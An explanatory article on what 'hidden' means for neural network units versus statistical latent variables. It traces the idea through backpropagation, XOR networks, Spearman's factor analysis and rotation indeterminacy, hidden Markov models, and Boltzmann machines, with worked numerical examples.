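# Hidden layers and latent variables in neural networks: what "hidden" means and why internal units are hard to interpret

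## What a hidden unit is and what a latent variable is

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers using many small computing elements, called units, arranged in layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The term "latent variable" comes from statistics, where it means a quantity that a probabilistic model assumes underlies the data but that is not recorded in them. This idea is about eighty years older than that of a hidden layer. "Latent" comes from the Latin for "lying hidden", and people who work on neural networks often use "latent" and "hidden" interchangeably, for example when they refer to the "latent space" of a hidden layer.

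Anyone with a copy of a trained network can compute the exact value of every hidden unit for a given input. It is harder to say what that value represents, because nobody assigned it a meaning. If a hidden unit estimates a latent variable, that variable gives the value its meaning. This interpretation is justified for some units, but others are only steps in a computation, so it helps to define hidden units and latent variables separately before comparing them.

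### Units, weights and layers

A unit takes in several numbers and gives out one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a function g, the activation function, to the total:

output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and c is the bias. "Activation" means the unit's output, or the list of outputs from a whole layer. In a threshold unit, g is a step function that outputs 1 if the total is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so with a bias of −0.5 the weighted sum has to reach 0.5 for the unit to output 1. A sigmoid unit instead uses a smooth curve, g(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at t = 0. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the smooth curve in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* because their training method follows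 the slope of the error, and a step function gives it no usable slope.

A layer is a set of units that process the same inputs in parallel. In the textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks*, Poole and Mackworth write a network as a chain of functions, fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), with one function for each layer. The last layer is the output layer and the others are hidden. "Feedforward" means that numbers pass only from earlier layers to later ones.

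A transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a neural network that keeps one long list of numbers for each word or word fragment of a text. Each layer takes this list, called the residual stream, as input and adds its result to it.

Training needs examples, each consisting of an input and a target, which is the output the network ought to give. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, measure the total error as

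E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the actual activation of an output unit, d is its target, and the sum runs over all examples and all output units. Training changes the weights so as to make E smaller. No term in the sum refers to a hidden unit. The weights leading into hidden units do change, but only because changing them alters the outputs further on. Hence the definition in the same paper: hidden units are those whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task". The paper applies this strictly. Some earlier networks had intermediate units with connections that their designers fixed by hand, and Rumelhart and his co-authors refuse to call these true hidden units, since they learn nothing.

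### One function, two sets of hidden units

The usual small example is "exclusive or", or XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single threshold unit cannot compute this because it outputs 1 only on one side of a straight line across the plane of inputs, and no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Two hidden units are enough, and there is more than one way to use them.

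In network A, both hidden units add a and b. One turns on when the sum reaches 0.5, so it computes OR; the other turns on at 1.5, so it computes AND. The output unit subtracts the AND activation from the OR activation and turns on at 0.5. Network B is a worked example from Rojas's *Neural Networks* (1996). One hidden unit turns on when a − b reaches 0.5 ("a without b"), and the other when b − a reaches 0.5 ("b without a"). The output unit adds their activations and turns on at 0.5.

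| a | b | A: OR | A: AND | A: output | B: a without b | B: b without a | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks have exactly zero error on the table, which contains every possible input, so more examples of XOR would give no reason to prefer one to the other.

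Reordering the hidden units cannot turn A into B, because the two hidden layers discard different information. In A, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same hidden pattern, so the hidden layer preserves how many inputs are on but not which one. In B, (0,0) and (1,1) produce the same pattern, so the hidden activations distinguish a alone from b alone but not neither from both.

Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, counted the combinations of functions that the units in a network of this shape can compute. A threshold unit with two inputs can compute 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of those inputs (all except XOR and its negation), so three units allow 14³ = 2,744 combinations. Sixteen of these compute XOR, or eight if swapping the two hidden units does not count as a change. An exhaustive search in Rojas gives the same sixteen. If the weights are equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range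 around zero, then by Bland's figures the combination in B occupies twice as much of the space of possible weights as the combination in A. This difference might make training more likely to arrive at B, though the reason would lie in the weights rather than in XOR itself.

Training can also produce a hidden unit that the designers did not plan. Rumelhart and colleagues first drew an XOR network by hand, with direct connections from input to output and a single hidden unit that came on when both inputs were on. They then trained a network with the same layout. After 558 passes through the four examples, it computed XOR, but its hidden unit came on when *neither* input was on.

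### Latent variables and posteriors

A latent variable model starts from the other end, with a story about how the data arose. Suppose a surveyor records whether each house in a street has a damp patch on a certain wall: x = 1 if it has, x = 0 if it has not. Behind the wall runs a pipe, and z = 1 if the pipe leaks. The surveyor never opens the wall, so the records contain x and not z. The model is

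p(x) = Σ_z p(x|z) p(z)

The formula multiplies the probability of each possible value of z by the probability of seeing x if z had that value, then adds the products. Here p(z) is the prior, the distribution of the latent variable before any data, and p(x|z) describes how the latent variable gives rise to what the surveyor sees.

A latent variable can explain a pattern in the observed data. If the surveyor also noted water bills, damp patches and high bills would tend to occur together, but the two might be unrelated among the leaking houses alone or among the sound houses alone. *A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models* (Farouni, 2017) lists this as one of two uses of a latent variable. The other is to let the statistician learn about the structure that may have generated the data.

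That learning takes the form of a posterior, the probability distribution over z once x is known. Say that three pipes in ten leak, p(z=1) = 0.3; that a leak produces a damp patch nine times in ten, p(x=1|z=1) = 0.9; and that a sound pipe has a damp patch in front of it two times in ten, p(x=1|z=0) = 0.2. Then

p(x=1) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41

p(z=1|x=1) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

The damp patch has raised the probability of a leak from 0.3 to about 0.66. A dry wall would have lowered it to 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05.

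A single sigmoid unit can produce both of these numbers. The way to find its weights is to work in log odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability that z = 1 divided by the probability that z = 0, because the sigmoid is exactly the function that turns log odds back into a probability. With x = 0 the log odds are ln(0.03/0.56) ≈ −2.927. The weight plays no part when the input is zero, so this must be the bias. With x = 1 the log odds are ln(0.27/0.14) ≈ 0.657, and the weight has to supply the difference, 3.584. The unit is therefore

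output = 1/(1 + e^(−(3.584x − 2.927)))

and it gives 0.66 for a damp wall and 0.05 for a dry one. (The match extends to whole layers of sigmoid units under certain conditions, which researchers worked out from 1990 on.)

For someone who already accepts the model, the unit estimates whether the pipe leaks. But the numbers 3.584 and −2.927 have no inherent connection to pipes, and they do not even determine the model's probabilities. A prior of 0.35 with likelihoods of 0.93 and 0.26 gives the same two outputs to two decimal places. One can work out the unit from the model, but recovering the model from the unit takes further assumptions.

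### Where the two ideas part

Even when the output equals a posterior probability, it is not the latent variable. The pipe either leaks or it doesn't, so z is 0 or 1, and the surveyor is still uncertain which after seeing the damp patch. But anyone who knows x and the weights can calculate the activation, 0.66, exactly.

Farouni suggests that an adequate working definition of a latent variable would require its posterior to spread over more than one value, so being unobserved is not enough. Suppose a measurement y equals 2e + 3, where e is random noise that nobody records. Anyone who sees y can solve for e, so the posterior puts all its probability on a single value and e does not qualify. Farouni's own positive example is the Tobit model from economics, in which the record shows an underlying quantity when it is positive and shows 0 when it is negative. A record of 0 could come from any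 negative value, so the underlying quantity qualifies, though Farouni admits that one could also call it partially observed.

An ordinary hidden activation is not a latent variable, because it is a fixed function of the input and has only one possible value once the input is given. A latent variable z belongs to a model of how the data arose, in which z comes first and the input x follows from it with some probability. Some networks also contain units that switch on at random, and those can be latent variables. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) describes this divide as running through the whole field, and asks whether hidden units are "considered latent random variables or as computational nodes."

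Hidden units and latent variables are easy to confuse in an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its own input after passing it through a hidden layer, usually one with some restriction that prevents plain copying. People commonly call the activations of that layer "latents". Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, points out that autoencoders with such a restriction, known as regularized autoencoders, have a probabilistic interpretation, but one that involves no intermediate latent variables. The network maps the input directly to the activations, so computing them takes little work, whereas calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible in many latent variable models.

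### Three senses of "hidden"

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for three conditions that need not occur together.

A quantity can be hidden because it is *unobserved in the data*, as the leak is. The meaning of z was clear from the start because the surveyor's model defines it as a leak, and opening the wall would reveal its value.

A unit can be hidden because it *has no target in training*, meaning that the training examples don't specify what its value should be. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams use the word in this sense, and the term "hidden unit" comes from it. Being hidden in this sense doesn't affect whether anyone can look at the unit afterwards.

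Finally, a unit can be hidden because it *lacks a label*. Researchers can read its exact value, but nobody knows what it means. Latent variables can also lack labels. Bengio calls them "anonymous" when the modeller includes them without deciding beforehand what they stand for, in the hope that training will find explanatory factors in the data.

Textbooks mix the senses of "hidden". In *Supervised Machine Learning*, a chapter from an earlier edition of their book, Poole and Mackworth describe hidden units as features that are "never directly observed". This is true in that the training data don't include values for these features, but anyone running the network can inspect every activation.

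Inspecting a network does not settle how to label its hidden units, even for XOR. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. It was small enough that they could try every sub-network, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each, they then looked for ways of reading the units as logic gates that agreed with the recorded activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in all. A single unit can have more than one such reading. For example, a unit that adds a and b, with no threshold, takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. It is an OR unit if "on" means above 0.5, and an AND unit if "on" means above 1.5.

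The total depends on a generous count, which treats the same gates in a different part of the network as a separate explanation. In a stricter test, the experimenter changes an activation and checks from the output whether the reading still holds. Méloux and colleagues applied this test to only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect ways of locating them in the network, with at least one for each algorithm. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer readings, at least up to four gates, so spare capacity seems to be part of the reason there are so many. But none of the single-gate networks they trained at various sizes had exactly one reading of its units as gates.

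## Latent variables in statistics, 1904 to the 1970s

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. They wanted to explain tables of test scores and found that several explanations fitted the same table equally well. The mathematics in their case is simple enough to do by hand.

### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, asked whether children who did well at school were also good at telling two musical notes apart. He had examination results for 33 pupils at a boys' preparatory school, and mainly used the 22 who took music lessons when comparing school results with pitch discrimination. The table gives his correlations. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when they have no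 linear relationship.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they mostly get smaller toward the right and the bottom. A single common cause would produce this pattern. Suppose each test i has correlation λᵢ with one underlying ability, and the tests share nothing else. Then the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ, so dividing a subject's correlation with Classics by its correlation with English should give the same ratio for each of the other four subjects. The ratios are 1.24 for French, 1.09 for mathematics, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music.

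Spearman's own check in 1904 used groups of tests. If the tests in group p all have correlation a with the common ability, and those in group q have correlation b, then the average correlation is a² inside p, b² inside q and ab between them, so

r_pq / √(r_pp × r_qq) = ab / √(a²b²) = 1

Spearman tested twelve pairs of groups and got an average of 1.00, with a mean deviation of 0.05. Closely related subjects were an exception. Comparing two Latin exercises with two French ones gave 0.86, so each pair had something in common that the other lacked.

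He also tested the formula on a case where he knew the hidden quantity. A man and a woman each shot repeatedly at numbered bands on a target, aiming at a prescribed series of numbers. The man's hits had a correlation of 0.52 with the woman's. His own rounds had a correlation of 0.74 with each other, and hers 0.36. From these figures, the formula gives a correlation of about 1 between the series they aimed at, which is correct because both aimed at the same series. This is a good test of the correction for noise, but it can't show that school marks also reflect a hidden quantity.

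Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", but he did not discuss its nature in the paper. Later, according to *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*, he sometimes equated the general factor, which he called *g*, with "mental energy".

### The factor model and its rotations

Later psychologists allowed for several factors. For one person's scores on p tests, the factor model is

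x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a person's scores, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across people, and f is the list of that person's values on m factors, where m is smaller than p. L is a table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor, and e holds whatever is specific to each test. Only x is observed. In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) points out that one can think of this model as a generative neural network with a single hidden layer, in which the factors produce the data.

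In the simplest version the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the entries of e are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other. Multiplying x by its own transpose and averaging over people then removes the cross terms and leaves

Σ = LLᵀ + Ψ

where Σ is the table of covariances between tests (here the same as correlations), Lᵀ is L with rows and columns swapped, and Ψ contains the variances of the specific parts. For two different tests, the formula says to multiply their loadings factor by factor and add up the products. Spearman's λᵢλⱼ is the case with one factor.

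Now let R be a rotation, a matrix with RRᵀ equal to the identity. Replace L by LR and f by Rᵀf. The fit does not change, because

(LR)(LR)ᵀ = LRRᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ

The predictions for each person stay the same as well, since (LR)(Rᵀf) = Lf.

In a two-factor model of four tests, vocabulary and reading load 0.8 on the first factor and 0 on the second, while arithmetic and number series load 0 on the first and 0.8 on the second. The right half of the table shows the same model after rotating the factors by 45 degrees, which gives each test two loadings of magnitude 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57.

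| Test | Verbal | Numerical | General ability | Verbal versus numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Number series | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

Both sets of axes give a correlation of 0.64 between vocabulary and reading (0.8 × 0.8 with the original axes, 0.32 + 0.32 with the new ones) and 0 between vocabulary and arithmetic (0.32 − 0.32 with the new ones). But they describe the same pupil differently. A pupil who is one unit above average in verbal ability and average in numerical ability on the original axes is 0.71 units above average in general ability on the new ones and leans 0.71 units toward the verbal side.

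In these data, a pupil's vocabulary score does not help predict their arithmetic score, even though every test loads positively on one factor, which makes "general ability" seem a natural name for it. The other factor exactly cancels the correlation those loadings imply, which a reader would miss by looking only at the "general ability" column.

(Four tests are really too few for two factors. Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, notes that the data then fail to fix even the specific variances. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.71 for vocabulary and reading would also give 0.64. The example simply assumes the loadings.)

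### Choosing the axes

Louis Thurstone, the American psychologist who did most to develop factor analysis with many factors, chose among sets of axes by a rule he called "simple structure". He rotated the axes until the table of loadings contained as many zeros as possible, so that each test depended on few factors and each pair of factors shared few tests. He thought this rule was obvious and complained in 1947 of "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Thurstone did the rotation by hand, plotting the factors two at a time and looking for points that clustered along two lines through the origin.

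Henry Kaiser's varimax rule of 1958 turned the search into a calculation. It picks the rotation that maximizes

v = Σ over columns [ mean of ℓ⁴ − (mean of ℓ²)² ]

where ℓ runs over the loadings in a column. The bracket is the variance of the squared loadings, which is large when some are big and the rest near zero. For the verbal and numerical columns above, each bracket is 0.2048 − 0.1024 = 0.1024, so v is about 0.20. After the 45-degree turn every squared loading is 0.32 and v is 0. Varimax therefore chooses "verbal" and "numerical".

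But varimax will return the tidiest table available for any data. If the factors are Gaussian, following the bell curve, the covariances determine the entire distribution of the scores, and Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that every rotation fits equally well. On that view, choosing varimax is a matter of taste. Textbooks continued to report both the theorem and the fact that rotated factors were often easier to interpret.

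In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) explain how both can be true. Two independent Gaussian factors of equal variance, plotted against each other, form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. By a theorem that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell in 1860, no other distribution of independent variables has this property. With any other distribution, the cloud has corners or streaks, which can show where the axes belong.

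Varimax can find the original factors when they are heavy-tailed, as measured by kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian. A variable that is 0 nine times in ten and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance has variance 0.1 and kurtosis 0.1/0.01 = 10. Rohe and Zeng prove that if the factors are independent and each has kurtosis above 3, then with unlimited data varimax recovers them, apart from their order and signs. They also prove that any variable with a finite fourth moment that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not all of the time, has kurtosis above 3. The zeros Thurstone looked for made tables readable, but in checking for them he was also, without knowing it, checking a condition under which the data can determine the correct axes. The result covers factor values,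 and it extends to the loadings if they meet the same conditions.

For example, Rohe and Zeng took 300,000 *New York Times* articles and recorded which of 102,660 words each contained. Plots of the leading principal components showed streaks at odd angles, and varimax rotated the streaks into line with the axes.

The theorem requires independent factors, but psychologists often expect abilities to be correlated. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, discuss the harder cases in which the number of factors grows or the factors' tails become nearly Gaussian. Thurstone had no remedy for a round cloud of points, and wrote that such a figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". All of this also depends on the model being linear. If unrestricted nonlinear functions replace L, even independent, non-Gaussian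 factors are not identifiable.

### Factor scores

Suppose that someone has settled the axes and knows every loading exactly. It would be natural to think that each pupil's verbal ability is now fixed, apart from some measurement error. In fact there are infinitely many different variables that could be the verbal factor. By the construction that Steiger sets out, every one of them in the four-test example has the form

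f = 0.488x₁ + 0.488x₂ + 0.469s

where x₁ and x₂ are the vocabulary and reading scores. The first two terms are the best linear estimate of the factor from the tests. The last term, s, can be *any* variable with mean 0 and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with all four tests. A column of suitable random numbers would do. Whatever s is, f has variance 1, has correlation 0.8 with each verbal test, and accounts for the whole correlation between them.

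If one analyst uses s and another uses −s, their two "verbal factors" correlate at only 0.56. For a pupil who scored 1 on both tests and has s = 1, one analyst gets a factor value of 1.44 and the other gets 0.51. Testing more pupils wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the loadings are known exactly.

In general, the lowest possible correlation between two such candidates is 2R² − 1, where R² is the share of the factor's variance that the tests can predict (0.78 here). In a teaching example from the Personality Project, three factors have R² values of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.82, and their lowest possible correlations are 0.86, 0.71 and 0.63.

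The statistician Edwin Wilson raised the problem in 1928, in a review of Spearman's book on *g*. According to Peeters, others soon showed that the arbitrary part vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit, and Louis Guttman later extended the analysis to several correlated factors and supplied an index of the problem's severity. The lowest correlation can rise quickly as tests are added, reaching 0.89 with ten tests that each load 0.8 on the verbal factor and 0.99 with a hundred. Steiger objects that adding tests helps only if they measure the same factor, and that nobody has said how to define an endless supply of such tests without circularity. This objection seems right for a psychologist with nine questionnaires, but it has less force where thousands of measurements are already available. Peeters recommends the factor model for data of that kind but doubts that it suits ordinary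 behavioural surveys.

Another reply is that the problem is only uncertainty about the factor's value. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that the factor has a posterior that does not shrink to a point, as with the leaking pipe, and that analysts should report the spread. Michael Maraun rejected this in 1996, in an exchange that ended without agreement. The posterior gives the right answer to "how high is this pupil's value, given the scores?" In the pipe example, there was something behind the wall to be uncertain about. Here, the question assumes that one particular variable is the factor, but all the candidates satisfy the model's equations.

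### A cause or a summary

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that latent variable models, as psychologists use them, make sense only if the latent variable exists independently of the tests used to measure it.

The main opposing view is that a factor is only a weighted sum of scores. In that case, a test made of items a and b would define one variable and a test made of b and c would define another, so nobody could state the hypothesis that all three items measure the same thing. Adaptive testing, which gives people different questions and compares them on one scale, would make no sense. A psychologist who concludes that John is more intelligent than Jane also accepts that this might be wrong, and latent variable theory gives the probability of a mistake. The conclusion can be wrong only if there is a true ordering of the two.

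Latent variable models also differ in whether the latent variable causes the observed ones or is determined by them. Dominant people agree with "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant. In contrast, a raise changes a person's socioeconomic status, and one can treat status as a summary of income, education and neighbourhood without supposing that it exists apart from them. Psychologists nearly always choose the first kind of model, and Borsboom and colleagues take this as a sign that psychologists are realists about latent variables in practice.

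This is a strong argument that someone who publishes error bars for intelligence can't consistently claim that intelligence is only a convenient sum. It doesn't show that the true value exists, and Borsboom and colleagues say that a good model fit doesn't show it either. They cite an earlier demonstration in which people tossed coins and the experimenter scored the tosses as if they were answers to test items. The results fitted a standard latent variable model perfectly. They also point out that a model with five continuous factors implies the same means and covariances as a model with six separate types of person. On that evidence, the "Big Five" personality traits could equally be six personality types.

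Even a realist can draw only limited causal conclusions from the usual data, which come from testing many people once each. These data can support the claim that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores, but not the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers. The model treats each person's intelligence as a constant, so one person's answers cannot vary with it. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger later objected that a real cause has to operate within individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom replied that the objection shows how strong the assumptions behind these models are.

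Steiger is much more sceptical of common factors. He describes an alternative, component analysis, which uses only weighted sums of the tests. Anyone can compute a component exactly, so the arbitrary s never arises, but components can't fully explain the correlations between tests in the way a common cause would. Sceptics can accept this limitation because they never believed in the common cause, but realists can't, so they need evidence from outside the table of correlations, such as an intervention that changes the supposed cause and thereby the scores.

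### Hidden Markov models

Factor analysts usually called their unobserved variables "factors". A note on measurement theory titled *Latent variables* credits the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld with popularizing the words "latent" and "manifest". From 1950 on, Lazarsfeld's latent variables could be categories instead of amounts. In such a model, each person belongs to one of a few unobserved classes, and the class affects their answers.

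Leonard Baum and Ted Petrie (1966), in *Statistical Inference for Probabilistic Functions of Finite State Markov Chains*, studied a model in which an unobserved category changes over time. At each step t the system is in one of a fixed number of states, zₜ. The next state depends only on the present one, which is what makes the sequence a Markov chain, and each observation xₜ depends only on the state at that moment:

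p(x, z) = p(z₁) p(x₁|z₁) × p(z₂|z₁) p(x₂|z₂) × p(z₃|z₂) p(x₃|z₃) × …

Suppose the surveyor of the damp wall comes back a month later. Over that month, a leaking pipe keeps leaking with probability 0.9, and a sound pipe starts to leak with probability 0.1. The probability of a leak was 0.66 after the first damp patch, so before the second visit it is 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1 ≈ 0.63. If the wall is damp again, it rises to 0.88. The second damp patch also raises the probability that the pipe was already leaking at the first visit, from 0.66 to 0.86, because the wall is more likely to be damp now if the pipe was leaking a month ago.

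Baum and Petrie worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton, which did research on codes for the US government. They called the observations "probabilistic functions" of a Markov chain. Accounts generally credit Lee Neuwirth, a mathematician at the same institute, with the later name "hidden Markov model". "Hidden" here means unobserved in the data. By the mid-1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM were using these models to recognize speech.

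The states of a hidden Markov model can be renumbered without changing the fit, but they have no axes to rotate. Petrie showed in 1969 that, when the number of states is known, renumbering is the only change that leaves the fit the same, apart from exceptional cases. The state numbers still have no meaning of their own. Cave and Neuwirth (1980), in *Hidden Markov Models for English*, fitted such models to ordinary English text, one letter at a time. With two states, one came to produce mostly vowels and the other mostly consonants. The text did not mark which letters were which, and Cave and Neuwirth supplied that interpretation themselves.

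## Hidden units enter neural networks, 1983 to 1992

The word "hidden" came to neural networks from hidden Markov models, through a conversation between the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Brown. In Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton recalls learning about the models from Brown, who had worked on speech recognition at IBM before coming to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate. Hinton thought "hidden" was "a great name for variables that you don't know what they're up to", and the two of them adopted it. The Wikiquote page *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes much the same story from his interview in Anderson and Rosenfeld's *Talking nets* (1998), an oral history of the field.

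Hinton remembers having the conversation while he was working on backpropagation, the method used to train the hidden units described in the first section. The name may be slightly older than his main work on that method. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, already divide the units of a different kind of network into "visible" and "hidden". They thank Brown and credit a mathematical point to a 1983 personal communication from him.

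The problem of training hidden units is older than the name. In an interview about his student years (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), Hinton discusses a network he built in Edinburgh in 1973 to draw capital letters stroke by stroke. He had to specify what every group of units should do at every step, because nobody knew how to train units without such instructions. He now calls the network "fully visible".

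In a hidden Markov model, "hidden" means that the data do not include the state. Hinton's remark about not knowing what the variables are up to gives the word a second meaning, that the variables have no label. The hidden units of 1985 were hidden in both senses, but with backpropagation, researchers soon also used the word for units that were not unobserved variables.

### The Boltzmann machine

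A Boltzmann machine is a network of units that switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their neighbours. Every connection works in both directions with the same weight. Each unit i has a state sᵢ, which is 1 (on) or 0 (off), and each overall pattern of states has a number called its energy:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σ bᵢsᵢ

The first sum runs over all pairs of units and the second over single units, with wᵢⱼ for weights and bᵢ for biases. A positive weight lowers the energy when both units it connects are on. Units update in turn. Each unit adds its bias to the weights from neighbours that are on, then switches on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−total)). This is the sigmoid curve from the first section, but here it gives a probability, and the unit itself is still either on or off.

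If the units keep updating in this way, the network settles into an equilibrium in which the probability of each overall pattern is proportional to e^(−E), so lower-energy patterns are more common. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution.

The visible units hold the data. During training, the experimenter fixes ("clamps") them to one example after another, but never clamps the hidden units. The aim is for the network, when it runs freely, to produce visible patterns with the same probabilities as the data. Ackley and colleagues showed that each weight can move toward this goal by a simple rule:

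change in wᵢⱼ = ε(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is how often units i and j are on together while the data are clamped, p′ᵢⱼ is the same measure when the network runs freely, and ε is a small step size. The rule reduces the mismatch between the two distributions, and Brown pointed out that this amounts to finding the weights most likely to have generated the data. Updating each weight requires information only about the two units it connects, even if one or both are hidden.

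Ackley and colleagues mention a case that pairwise connections cannot handle. Three visible units always have even parity, meaning that an even number of them are on. If the four permitted patterns, 000, 011, 101 and 110, are equally common, each unit is on half the time and each pair is on together a quarter of the time, just as with three independent coin tosses. A network with only the three visible units, starting from weights of zero, therefore already matches every pᵢⱼ, and the rule changes nothing, even though the network produces forbidden patterns half the time. Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann Machines*, notes that learning without hidden units cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum, so zero weights are the best this network can do.

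One hidden unit is enough to fix this. Each visible unit gets a bias of −1, and each pair of visible units gets a weight of −3. The hidden unit gets a bias of −7 and a weight of 6 to each visible unit. The energies are then as follows.

| Visible units on | Energy with hidden unit off | Energy with hidden unit on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 |

The lowest possible energy is 0 for even patterns and 1 for odd patterns. With these weights, the network produces even patterns about 68% of the time, and multiplying every weight and bias by five raises this to 99.3%. Reaching 100% would require infinite weights. Ackley and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments and avoided it by occasionally flipping a bit in the training patterns, so that no pattern was strictly impossible.

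The hidden unit in this example tends to be on when at least two visible units are on, so among the permitted patterns it separates 000 from the other three. It does not represent parity. Other weights would fit the data equally well with a hidden unit that separates 011 from the rest, or 101, or 110. The data require a hidden unit but do not determine which of these four roles it has.

Hinton writes that hidden units in a Boltzmann machine "act as latent variables", and they meet the strict definition. With one visible unit on, the two energies in the table are 1 and 2, so the hidden unit is on with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. This is a posterior, like the 0.66 for the leaking pipe, and the unit's state is a random draw from it. (The connections have no direction, so nothing in the network corresponds to the pipe leaking first and the wall getting damp afterwards. But one can always rewrite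 the joint distribution as a prior for the hidden units and a probability of the visible pattern given them.)

### The encoder problem

Ackley and colleagues used a task with a known best solution to see what hidden units would learn to represent. Their network had two groups of four visible units, with two hidden units between them. In every training example, one unit in the first group and its counterpart in the second were on. The groups had no direct connections, so information could pass between them only through the hidden units. Two on-off units have exactly four joint states, so each of the four examples needs its own two-bit code.

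All weights started at zero. First, the units within each visible group began to inhibit one another, so that usually only one was on at a time. Then the hidden units developed connections to the visible units. At this stage, some codes were typically used twice and others not at all. Two visible units that shared a code kept coming on together when the network ran freely, which never happened in the training patterns except through added noise. The learning rule therefore made them inhibit each other, and their codes gradually became different. In all 250 runs, the network reached four distinct codes, after a median of 110 learning cycles and at most 1,810.

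But success does not settle what either hidden unit stands for. Call the four examples red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. These names are for the reader only, since the network receives four signals that are all equally unlike one another. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the codes. Swapping the two hidden units, or exchanging on and off in either of them, changes nothing of interest, and together these changes group the assignments into sets of eight. That leaves three different solutions. Each hidden unit has to divide the examples two against two, and there are only three ways to do that:

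| Example | Colour | Shape | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any two of the last three columns give each example its own code. One run might end with a colour unit and a shape unit, and another with a colour unit and a unit that is on for red squares and blue circles. The training data are symmetric across the four examples, so each of the three solutions should occur in a third of runs. The meaning of the latent variables therefore depends on chance, even though this is a proper latent variable model that has fitted its data as well as it can.

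A third hidden unit removes the ambiguity, which is surprising because spare units seemed to make the small XOR networks harder to read. In all 200 runs with three hidden units, the network adjusted its codes until every pair differed in at least two places. The only sets of four three-bit codes with this property are the four with an even number of 1s and the four with an odd number. Both sets require the hidden units to use all three columns of the table, so every run reaches the same solution, up to reordering and flipping. One unit in that solution still has the "mixed" meaning, for which English has no convenient word.

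The extra capacity helps only because the network spreads its codes out. With three hidden units there are only eight possible codes, so eight examples need all of them. Counted the same way, this version has 8!/48 = 840 different solutions. Ackley and colleagues ran it 20 times for 4,000 cycles each. The network found all eight codes in 16 runs and seven in the other four.

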